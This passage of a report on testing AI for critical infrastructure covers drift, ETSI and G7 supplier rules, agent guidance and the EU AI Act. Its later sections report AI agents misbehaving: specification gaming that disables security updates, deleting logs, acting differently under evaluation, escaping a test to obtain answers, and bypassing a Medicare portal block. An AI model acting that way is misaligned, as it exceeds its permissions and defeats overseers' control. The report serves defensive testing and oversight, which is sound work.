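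Even a careful operator needs time to detect such a change. Suppose a model sets a dose every minute and normally gets 0.1 per cent of doses badly wrong. Staff check 100 randomly chosen doses a week and investigate if two or more were badly wrong. At the normal failure rate, this rule triggers a needless investigation about once every four years. If drift raises the failure rate to 1 per cent, the rule triggers an investigation in only 26 per cent of weeks, so staff take almost four weeks on average to notice. By then, the model has got about 380 doses badly wrong. The operator can detect drift sooner by checking more doses or accepting more needless investigations, but still needs a limit on the pump until the drift is detected.

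If a conventional controller takes over as a fallback whenever the model receives strange inputs, a rising number of takeovers may be an early sign of drift. Schweighofer and colleagues found companies that did not log these takeovers, and others that had never tested the filter for strange inputs separately from the model.

Updates cause a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) warns that full certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, may be difficult for AI systems that keep changing. It recommends SESIP, a lighter scheme, for a clearly defined AI component in a fixed configuration. The evaluation would cover the model and its weights, the program code around it, its interfaces, the software it depends on, and the mechanism for updates and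 retraining. GlobalPlatform is the industry body behind SESIP, so it is not neutral, but its advice to define exactly what the certificate covers is sound. An auditor who has approved the update mechanism can vouch that only the manufacturer can install a new model, but not that the new model works. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes one attempt to check that through measurements throughout a system's life.

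### How far had the methods come?

The 2022 white paper proposed the Certification Readiness Matrix to track the progress of all these methods. Its rows are the phases of an AI system's life, plus the system's organisational setting, use and physical surroundings. Its columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability and explainability, traceability, and risk management. Each cell can be scored from 0 (no audit is possible) to 10 (a full audit is possible).

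Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues filled in the matrix from ten talks at their workshop. They say they based the scores on experience and intuition because they had not yet worked out scoring rules. Traceability, risk management and some aspects of performance scored best, since auditors can largely adapt older methods to them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most progress, and Berghoff and colleagues thought that breakthroughs allowing full audits of them were unlikely in the near future. Three years later, Schweighofer and colleagues still described many of the technical questions as a matter of research, and found that accredited certification schemes concentrated on management or on individual aspects of performance.

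The white paper does not print the matrices for individual cases, to avoid misunderstandings, but it describes one in words. Microsoft presented a process for managing AI development that records which data, settings and tests led to each version of a model. It directly covers only the matrix columns for traceability and risk management. It can help with security, robustness and explainability if the company makes them conditions for releasing a model, but somebody still has to supply the tests, because a model with perfect development records can still fail in conditions such as rain.

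The published matrix looks better than any single case because each cell shows the highest score from all the talks. Suppose auditors could examine a medical app's performance at level 8 and its robustness at level 2, and a vehicle's performance at level 3 and its robustness at level 7. The combined matrix would show 8 for performance and 7 for robustness, although each system scores high on only one of them.

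The white paper's contributors planned to write scoring rules within a year and then update the matrix. Thirteen months later, von Twickel's slides still referred to the May 2022 version. He suggested comparing several matrices to show differences between uses of AI and changes over time. Such comparisons need the missing scoring rules, because without them a score could rise from 4 to 6 either because test methods improved or because a different group of authors assigned it.

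## What must suppliers of AI test and disclose under the security codes?

A waterworks that buys its dosing model can run only some of these tests itself, because the supplier holds the training data, the earlier versions and often the model's parameters. For the rest, the waterworks relies on what the supplier has tested and will disclose. Cybersecurity authorities have written several codes on supplier testing and disclosure. The most detailed began as British guidance and became a European standard in December 2025.

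### From joint guidelines to a European standard

Britain's NCSC published its Guidelines for Secure AI System Development in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on this advice with stricter, numbered provisions, most of which name the party responsible. The Code is voluntary. In a 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents supported the government's plan, which included submitting the Code to the standards body ETSI as the basis for an international standard.

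ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles and 72 individual items in it, covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. After collecting comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for countries to publish or endorse the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

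The new status does not by itself make the text binding. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the text as a way to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, particularly for high-risk systems. But *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the text, lists no related directive or regulation. A supplier should not assume, then, that following the text brings the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives.

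The UK government promised to update its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) to match ETSI's text, but the Code still showed no update in May 2026. This makes no difference for testing, because the main testing provisions are identical in both.

### Who has to test, and when?

Both texts use "developer" for an organisation that creates or adapts a model and "system operator" for one that puts it to use. A waterworks that buys a model is an operator. If it retrains the model on readings from its own river, it adapts the model and so also takes on the developer's duties. A dealer that sells the model without developing or deploying it is probably outside the Code, according to the government's examples. A waterworks that buys through a dealer therefore needs a way to reach the developer.

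In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it must meet every requirement that applies to it.

| Event | What the standard asks for | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model, application or system as part of a security assessment | Developer | Shall |
| Choosing a released model | Run its evaluations again | Developer and operator | Shall |
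| Before deployment | Test the system, with the developer's support | Operator | Shall |
| Any security test | Use independent testers with skills relevant to the AI system | Developer and operator | Should |
| Major update | Treat it as a new version and repeat the security tests | Developer | Should |
| In operation | Log what the system and its users do | Operator | Shall |
| In operation | Analyse the logs and watch for changes in performance | Mainly the operator | Should |

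The provision on release requires developers to have tested everything they release "as part of a security assessment process", but it does not specify a test method, number of cases or pass mark. A supplier that attacked its model 1,000 times, succeeded 400 times and released it anyway would meet this provision. It might breach another, which requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI does not define "withstand", and it accepts elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite all controls. One auditor could therefore fail the model because of the 400 successful attacks, while another could accept it because the supplier had documented them.

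ETSI covers the methods for judging conformity in a separate document, TS 104 216. It was still in development in January 2026, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

The entry on major updates is the weakest in the table because retraining can change a model's behaviour as much as building a new one. An auditor could argue that a retrained model is a newly released model and falls under the stricter rule. The supplier could reply that ETSI would then have had no reason to write a separate recommendation for major updates. An operator can avoid this dispute by requiring the repeat tests in the contract.

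A customer can also keep its own test cases and run them on every new version. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) suggests that suppliers give customers at least a month's notice of an update and at least a month to try it. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 299 independent tests without a failure, which a customer running ten a day can just finish in a month.

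Independent testing is probably recommended rather than required because of its cost. In ETSI's example of a small organisation that gives away a language model, volunteers from the open-source community do much of the testing, and the organisation hires outside experts if it can afford them. This arrangement is reasonable for a free model, but a company that sells models to power stations has less justification for skipping independent testing.

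### What suppliers have to disclose

The standard recommends, but does not require, that suppliers share their test findings with customers and provide documentation on the sources of the training data, the intended scope and the suggested frequency of reviews.

Suppliers must still tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve and about security updates. They must also provide whatever operators need to write guidance for their own users, and that guidance has to cover the system's limitations and potential failure modes. An operator can use this duty to obtain much of what a test report would contain. If the supplier's tests showed that the dosing model often misjudges cold, muddy water, the supplier must disclose that limitation even if it withholds the report.

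Suppliers must also release a cryptographic hash for each model component they make available. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one parameter in the file produces a different hash. The waterworks calculates the hash of the file it received, and if this matches the published hash, it has the same file that the supplier hashed. The check cannot show whether that file already contained a backdoor.

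In May 2025, authorities from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published a joint paper on AI data security that recommends hashes and digital signatures for data sets. An auditor can test this protection by changing one value, such as a turbidity reading, in a copy of the training data and checking whether the supplier's training software rejects the copy.

ETSI requires developers who use data from public sources to document where it came from and how they used it. It also recommends recording the web address and time of each download. If researchers later find that a website carried poisoned data for one week in March, a developer with these records can check whether it downloaded anything from that site that week.

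### A fraud detector as an example

ETSI's guide gives examples for each provision. In one, a mid-sized software company further trains a freely available classification model and offers it as a fraud detection system. Others include a hospital's health-advice chatbot and a council's planning assistant, but none of the guide's main scenarios involves a system that controls a physical process.

To meet the provision on testing before release, the company first works out which attacks its system is likely to face. The most relevant is evasion, in which a fraudster designs a payment to look harmless. The company tests the model against such payments. It also checks the application and its interfaces for ordinary weaknesses, using published lists from the software security organisation OWASP. To follow the recommendation on independence, it uses accredited outside testers.

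The company then shares its findings with its customers. In the guide's example, the model rejects fewer evasion attempts when the payment goes to a vendor the customer has already used legitimately. The guide gives no figures, but the made-up ones below show why a bank would want to know this.

| Disguised payments | Tested | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| To new vendors | 500 | 450 | 90% |
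| To known vendors | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

A fraudster who discovers the pattern will imitate payments to known vendors, and the model will then block only 70 per cent of attempts. A bank that sees only the total of 80 per cent would expect 20 of every 100 disguised payments to get through instead of 30, and would underestimate the losses by a third. If it sees the full table, it can add a telephone check for large payments to known vendors.

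Another recommendation is that developers check that outputs do not allow operators or users to reverse engineer the non-public parts of a model. Following it makes the model harder for customers to test. For the fraud detector, the guide suggests replacing explicit results with risk categories. A bank that receives scores from 0 to 100 can try out different alarm thresholds and count the false alarms at each. If it receives only "low", "medium" or "high", it cannot fine-tune the threshold, and it may not notice the model drifting until payments begin to change category. For critical services, it is usually better to give the operator the scores under a confidentiality agreement and show other users only the categories.

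ETSI also allows companies to use poorly documented models, provided they justify the choice in writing, assess the risks and add safeguards. In the guide, the fraud detection company picks an undocumented model because it produces fewer false positives than any other. It then scans the model files for attacks, tests the model's robustness and tries it out on low-risk cases first. The guide also suggests a contract with former members of the model's development team to help with testing. Few waterworks could arrange such a contract, so they would do better to insist on documentation.

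### ANSSI's limit on automatic actions

ETSI's standard allows an AI system to have any permission on other systems that it needs for its function, as long as someone has assessed the risk. The 2024 security recommendations for generative AI from France's ANSSI are stricter, and advise organisations not to let such systems take critical actions on their IT automatically. If a water company wanted a language model to restart its servers when they fail, ETSI's provision would allow the model to do so unattended after a risk assessment, but under ANSSI's recommendation a person would have to approve any restart that counts as critical.

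ANSSI's recommendation is also easier to test. An auditor can list the commands the model's account can issue, mark the critical ones with the operator's help, and try each critical command on a copy of the system. The system fails the test if any of them runs without approval. The operator still has to decide which commands are critical. Restarting a print server, for example, is probably not critical.

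ANSSI took a more flexible position in a February 2025 paper on AI and cyber risk, published with authorities from several other countries. The paper recommends that organisations match a system's autonomy to their risk analysis and to how critical its actions are. This flexibility makes sense because the paper covers more than generative AI. A small model that balances electrical loads in milliseconds is useless if a person has to approve each step, whereas a language model that proposes a server restart can usually wait a minute for approval.

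### A parts list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance of 12 May 2026 (2026) gives suppliers a common structure for much of this information. It compares a software bill of materials to an ingredient list and sorts the contents of the AI list into seven clusters. The AI list supplements the ordinary list of software components, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) appeared in July.

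The table shows a much shortened entry for a fictional dosing system. The clusters are the G7's, and the details are made up.

| Cluster | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | The supplier generated and signed this list on 1 September 2026, after building the software |
| System-level properties | AquaDose 4.0 reads flow, chlorine and turbidity from the plant's data server and sends a dose to the control system |
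| Models | DoseModel 2.3, trained further from the open model FlowBase 1.1; hash of the model file; known weakness: water below 5 degrees |
| Dataset properties | About 105,000 hourly readings from three river plants, 2021 to 2024; no personal data |
| Infrastructure | One industrial computer on the plant's own network |
| Security properties | Encrypted connections; separate login for updates; link to a database of known vulnerabilities |
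| Key performance indicators | Dose within 5 per cent of the correct value in 98.7 per cent of test cases |

Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in FlowBase 1.1. A water company with 40 AI systems can search its lists for that name and find the affected systems within minutes. Without the lists, it has to ask every supplier, and some may not know. The company can also use the lists to verify the model file, see where the plant's data go and notice that all the training data came from rivers, which is a warning if its plant uses groundwater. To make such searches routine, it has to connect the lists to other tools. IT-Administrator reports that the G7 authorities consider a list insufficient without vulnerability scanners, security advisories and a system for managing updates.

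The entry on performance is much less useful. If the supplier tested 300 cases, 98.7 per cent means 4 failures, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. With 39 failures in 3,000 cases, it could plausibly be as high as about 1.7 per cent. The average may also conceal poor performance in one season. If only 20 of the 300 cases were from spring and all 4 failures were among them, the model failed in a fifth of the spring cases. An operator needs the test report to check the number of cases and the results by season, but the ETSI standard does not require the supplier to provide it.

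The operator in this example also cannot tell how independently the system acts. AquaDose sends a dose to the control system, but the list does not show whether a person has to approve the dose before the pump responds. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that the working group considered a separate element for autonomy and decided against it, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. Even so, an operator has to know how autonomous a system is to decide how thoroughly to test it, and suppliers could state this in one line.

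The supplier's digital signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries are accurate. For example, a supplier might leave out FlowBase because an engineer forgot to record it. The buyer can reduce this risk by asking for a list generated after the software was built, since an earlier one may not match the finished product. The list has a field for whether it was generated before or after the build.

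### Can a bad model meet the standard?

EN 304 223 sets no minimum accuracy. A waterworks could therefore use a dosing model that gets one dose in ten badly wrong in every season, even when nobody is attacking it, without either the waterworks or the supplier clearly breaching a requirement. This could happen even if the supplier had tested the model thoroughly against attacks, published the hashes and told the waterworks about the error rate, and the waterworks had tested the system before deployment and logged everything it did.

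A few provisions come close to covering reliability. Operators should analyse their logs to ensure that models "continue to produce desired outputs", and should monitor performance over time. But the standard recommends this monitoring to detect changes in behaviour that could affect security, and a model that has performed equally badly since the first day shows no change. The requirement to withstand unexpected inputs might cover readings from muddy spring water, but probably not failures on ordinary readings.

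ETSI's guide goes further, listing reduced reliability among the dangers of skipping tests before deployment and suggesting functional and performance tests alongside security tests. In its chatbot example, the developers check how accurate the answers are and how the chatbot performs under load. These tests are only examples, and a supplier may meet the provisions in other ways.

The UK government gives two main reasons for a code that deals only with security. First, AI has different risks from other software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Second, suppliers need to know the minimum they have to do. The government publishes its cybersecurity codes as modules and treats this one as an addendum to its code for software. ETSI likewise left the misuse of AI out of its guide, but argued that better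 security will reduce misuse.

The narrow scope is also practical. Acceptable error rates differ so much between operators that if authorities had tried to set accuracy requirements for every use, they would probably have published much later or written requirements too vague to check.

Buyers may expect too much of a product that meets the ETSI standard. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, encouraged this expectation when he said in ETSI's announcement (2026) that the work behind the standard gives organisations "full confidence" in the resilience, trustworthiness and security of AI systems. The provisions support the more modest claim that the supplier has considered the known attacks, tested for security and documented certain facts. The same caution applies to the OT principles, which refer plant operators to ETSI's security documents.

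ETSI deals with reliability in other publications. TS 104 008, a specification for continuous conformity assessment that ETSI (2026) announced in January, covers quality and safety as well as security. Another ETSI report describes test methods and quality criteria for machine learning, including robustness, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS. A waterworks cannot hold its supplier to any of this if their contract mentions only EN 304 223. The contract should also state the accuracy the waterworks needs, the water conditions in which the model must achieve it and the number of independent test cases, and require the supplier to report the results season by season.

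## What do the authorities say about AI agents in critical services?

The chlorine-dosing model turns sensor readings into one number, which a tester can compare with the right dose. An AI agent instead carries out a series of actions, such as reading records, choosing a date, ordering a part and writing to the crew. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which gives government, critical infrastructure and industry guidance on AI agents. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The agencies advise these organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

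### What an agent adds to a model

The guidance mainly concerns agents built around a large language model. The developer connects the model to tools (other software that it can operate), outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. Permissions determine what the agent can do with each tool. Its goal may be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server". Some agents create further agents for parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes in a shorter text that people still set the goals, constraints and permissions.

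The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. If it can only read a waterworks' maintenance records, a wrong conclusion about a pump leads to a bad recommendation, but if it can also issue work orders, the same conclusion may take the pump out of service. The tester therefore has to examine the whole system, including its access rights. When a supplier connects another tool, the operator has to test the system again, even if the model is unchanged.

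The agencies consider analysing each component separately insufficient. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which they refer readers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts start with a loss they want to prevent, such as a district without water. They map who or what controls each part of the system, then ask how each control action could contribute to the loss. An action may be wrong in itself, missing when needed, badly timed, or too long or too short.

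For example, a district would lose its water if pump A were shut down for maintenance while pump B was out of order. This could happen even if each component passed its own test. The agent may have picked a date when the crew was free, the database may have been accurate the evening before, and the work-order system may have correctly accepted a valid order.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

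| Category | What goes wrong | Scenario in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool of a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates its parts poorly | An attacker who controls a scheduling component exploits old authorisations and reaches billing and refunds |
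| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way its developers did not intend, or someone exploits it | A user asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents produce invented results, which other agents accept as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct the cause | A payment goes wrong after several agents worked on it, and the logs are fragmented |

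The categories overlap. The update agent in the third scenario did what a user asked, but the user was not in the privileged IT group and the agent did not need to delete logs. Removing its permission to delete them solves the problem without changing the model. Restricting permissions helps less against what the agencies call specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In their example, an agent that has to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. If managing updates is part of its job, the operator cannot simply remove that permission.

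### What the agencies ask for

Before choosing an agent, an organisation should consider whether it could simplify the task or drop it. If it goes ahead, it should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the access it needs, and keep a register of approved agents and tools. It should also prepare a way to return to an earlier working version.

The agencies want developers to test agents in a sandbox, an environment separated from live systems, and to vary the agents' tools, how much autonomy they have and whether other agents are present. They also suggest running the same prompt several times and selecting the best response, to help show what the agent can do as well as what it usually does. After testing, the operator should extend the agent's access and autonomy in stages.

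Once the agent is in use, the operator should monitor its tool calls and intermediate steps as well as its outputs, and compare the agent's own reports with independent logs it cannot alter. The system should check permissions at every request, and credentials for powerful actions should be short-lived. The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether the agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval.

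The agencies say a person should approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, connecting outside the network or deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, and a small waterworks could not introduce them all. An appendix of prerequisites, including strong authentication and minimal permissions, comes closest to setting priorities. The agencies also do not define "low-risk". A utility could reasonably count a task as low-risk if staff can notice and reverse any mistake before it affects the supply. That would exclude any task that controls the plant directly. The agencies wrote the guidance for IT environments and refer readers to the OT principles for AI in industrial plants.

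### How mature are the evaluations?

The agencies say that the results of many evaluations can change after a slight rewording of the prompt, vary from scenario to scenario and only partly reflect real use. An agent might refuse to "delete the logs", for instance, but comply when asked to "tidy up the log folder". The agencies conclude that such gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good test results may not carry over to normal operation.

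This is hard to reconcile with their advice to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope. If the evaluations are unreliable, a series of good results is weak evidence for granting more access. The agencies' conclusion is a better basis for that decision. Until the methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. Before granting a new permission, an operator can ask what the worst possible use of it would be and whether anyone could undo the damage, without having to predict how the agent will usually behave.

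The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is an addendum for system owners to the agency's general 2024 guidelines on securing AI. The agency's page, dated 17 June 2026, presents it as a consultation text, although Computer Weekly puts its release in October 2025. Computer Weekly also reports that another Singaporean authority, IMDA, was developing guidelines for testing agentic applications, based on its starter kit for testing applications that use language models. The six agencies, by contrast, ask security practitioners and researchers to develop better evaluations.

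### A maintenance agent at a water utility

A made-up example shows how a utility could turn this advice into tests. The utility's agent plans inspections and repairs from the business network and has six permissions. The testers run every test on a copy of the utility's systems.

| Permission | Test | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensor history and maintenance notes | Put an instruction to postpone all work into one of the notes; the schedule must not change | None |
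| Read the staff roster | Request a technician's medical records; the roster system must refuse | None |
| Schedule and move visual inspections | Replay past weeks and count double bookings and missed deadlines | None, but the planner can undo any change |
| Order parts for up to €500 a week | Try one order of €1,200, then three of €400; the ordering system must stop the excess in both cases | A buyer, above the limit |
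| Send messages to the crew | Try an address outside the company; the mail server must block it | None |
| Propose a pump shutdown | Send the shutdown order without approval; the work-order system must reject it | The shift supervisor, every time |

A person should also approve any postponement of a safety inspection. The agent has no permission to delete records, alter control settings or change its own access rights. The testers should still try all three, and each attempt must fail and raise an alert.

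The tests of the roster, the ordering system, the mail server and the shutdown order check limits outside the model. A few attempts usually show whether such a limit works, and the result still holds if the supplier replaces the model but leaves the limit unchanged. The results of the tests with the hidden instruction and the inspection schedule depend on the model. Its outputs vary, so testers have to repeat these tests many times, and start again whenever the model changes. A utility can therefore avoid a lot of testing by enforcing a limit in the surrounding software instead of writing it into the agent's instructions.

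Permissions that are harmless alone may be harmful together. An agent that can read the roster and message the crew could tell everyone that a colleague is on sick leave. Six permissions form 15 pairs, which a tester can work through in a day or two. But if a task has 20 steps and each step uses one of the six, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Testers can't try them all, so they need something like STPA to find the dangerous ones.

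The supervisor's approval also needs testing. The testers could mix ten unsafe shutdown proposals, such as the one that shuts down pump A while pump B is broken, into a month of ordinary ones and count how many the supervisor rejects. If the supervisor approves six of the ten, the approval step offers much less protection than the table suggests.

### Errors over twenty steps

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 18 per cent of 20-step jobs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

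| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

In practice, an agent's steps depend on each other. If the agent takes the wrong pump number from an ambiguous note in step 2, it goes on to check the history, order the parts and book the crew for the wrong pump. One malicious instruction in its memory can likewise affect every later step.

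If the 20 steps of a job have an average success rate of 99 per cent, the whole job can succeed anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent of the time. The rate is 80 per cent if no two errors fall in the same job, because each step then spoils a different 1 per cent of jobs. It is 99 per cent if all the errors fall in the same 1 per cent of jobs. Fewer jobs then go wrong, but every step of those jobs is wrong. A work order that consistently names the wrong pump is also harder to spot than one in which the pump and the parts don't match.

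Checks between the steps can help. If a check catches and corrects 80 per cent of errors immediately, the failure rate per step falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and the success rate over 20 independent steps rises from 82 to 96 per cent. The agencies suggest redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. But two agents built on the same model may misread a note in the same way, so the second would confirm the first one's mistake. The agencies also recommend confirming critical details against several sources. Comparing the pump number with the utility's equipment register would probably catch more errors than asking a second agent.

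Testing complete jobs avoids the assumption that steps are independent. To infer from single steps that at least 99 per cent of 20-step jobs succeed, a tester would have to show a failure rate of at most about 0.05 per cent per step, which takes nearly 6,000 steps without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. Running 299 complete jobs without a failure supports the same claim with about the same number of steps (5,980), and also tests for errors that carry over from one step to the next.

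### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its evaluations had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to obtain the solution to the test. OpenAI was measuring the models' maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed in response that the test did not reflect normal use, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that usually restrict such activity. It also repeated much of the joint guidance, including giving agents minimal permissions, requiring human approval for high-impact actions and isolating agents.

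In another case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

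A maintenance agent has more in common with the Medicare case than with the Hugging Face case, because nobody asks it to attack anything. Unwanted actions also occur outside tests. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Australia's cyber security centre responded by reminding organisations of the joint guidance. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* quotes the Directorate's annual threat report of 27 October, which lists "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among the new threats.

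These incidents change what operators should understand by isolated test infrastructure. The staged testing in the OT principles protects the plant from an unfinished model. When the model is an agent, the test environment also has to protect everyone else, and the software meant to contain it may have undiscovered flaws. The Directorate's separate advice on isolating vital systems in a crisis defines isolation strictly. Its official Heidi Hutchison explained in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that it means disconnecting a system completely from outside networks, including the company's own office network and especially the internet. A test environment that reaches the internet through an intermediate server would not meet that definition.

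Full isolation makes the test less realistic, because a maintenance agent needs suppliers' catalogues and email to do its work. The utility can imitate these with a copy of a catalogue, a mail server that delivers nothing and passwords that work only in the test. These imitations should sometimes refuse a request, since the trouble on the Medicare portal began with a refusal. The testers could lock a maintenance record that the agent needs. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, so an agent fails the test if it tries to reach the record another way.

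Before starting the agent, the testers should try ordinary connections to confirm that nothing gets out. They should also log network traffic outside the environment, where the agent cannot alter the logs, and have someone read them during the test. OpenAI noticed the Medicare access only in August and notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, through a public disclosure mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. ABC Color's *Australia alerta de una amenaza cibernética sin precedentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later admitted to a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough.

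The Directorate's July response is for organisations that adopt agents, and it sets no requirements for developers' test environments. The Australian government now plans to require AI companies to report incidents with rogue agents to the Directorate and the affected organisation, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The government hopes to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. The duty as described would fall on AI companies, so it may not cover a utility whose own maintenance agent enters a supplier's system. The utility and its AI supplier should therefore agree in their contract who informs the affected organisation, and how quickly.

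## Which laws and international standards set test requirements, and are they ready?

Almost all the advice from cybersecurity authorities is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 will require suppliers of some AI systems for critical infrastructure to test them before sale. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the standards meant to explain how to meet them are still drafts.

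### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk?

The Act's detailed requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these requirements fall on the provider, the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses. One entry, described in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not cover hospitals or banks, but other entries cover some of their systems, such as credit scoring.

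An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* names civil aviation and rail as areas where a system outside the Annex III entry could still be high-risk in this way.

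Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The new Article 6(1a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience. But Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its supplier calls it an optimiser.

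The Commission gives examples, which rest on draft guidelines.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensor in a monitoring system; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Maintenance forecasts for a pipeline whose safety systems work independently |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings to the control room |
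| Road traffic | Control of traffic lights; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic analysis that does not change any signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Control of fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Forecasts of network load |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. The Commission excludes robots that patrol power plants because they can only detect problems, but the system for weak bridges also only detects problems and is high-risk. For outage warnings, the Commission argues that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage. This addresses false alarms but not missed warnings, which could leave the control room unprepared. The Commission argues more convincingly that such warnings are one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without them.

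It is hard to say whether the chlorine-dosing model is a safety component. According to *Recital 55* of the Act, safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. The Commission compares the bridge system to an emergency button, which isn't needed for normal operation. The dosing model is part of normal operation, which counts against including it. But a wrong dose could make people ill, and the amended definition includes components whose failure endangers health.

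A fixed upper limit on the pump prevents only doses that are too high. If the model adds almost no chlorine, germs survive, so the plant would also need an independent alarm for low chlorine. The supplier might argue that the limit prevents harm even when the model is wrong, and the Commission accepts a similar argument for the gas pipeline. Until the guidelines are final, though, a supplier would be wise to treat the chlorine model as high-risk. The model that forecasts generator failures probably falls outside the rules, because the Commission excludes most predictive maintenance.

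### What the provider has to achieve and test

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the main technical requirements. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life. The article does not define "appropriate", but it adds some detail on each property.

The provider must state the level of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. This is the easiest duty to check, because the figure is either there or missing. For example, a dosing supplier could write that 98 per cent of doses are within 5 per cent of the correct value. Article 15 does not explicitly require the number of test cases or separate results for each season, so the figure may not show a weakness during snowmelt. The waterworks could not demand even this figure under ETSI's EN 304 223, which sets no accuracy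 requirement.

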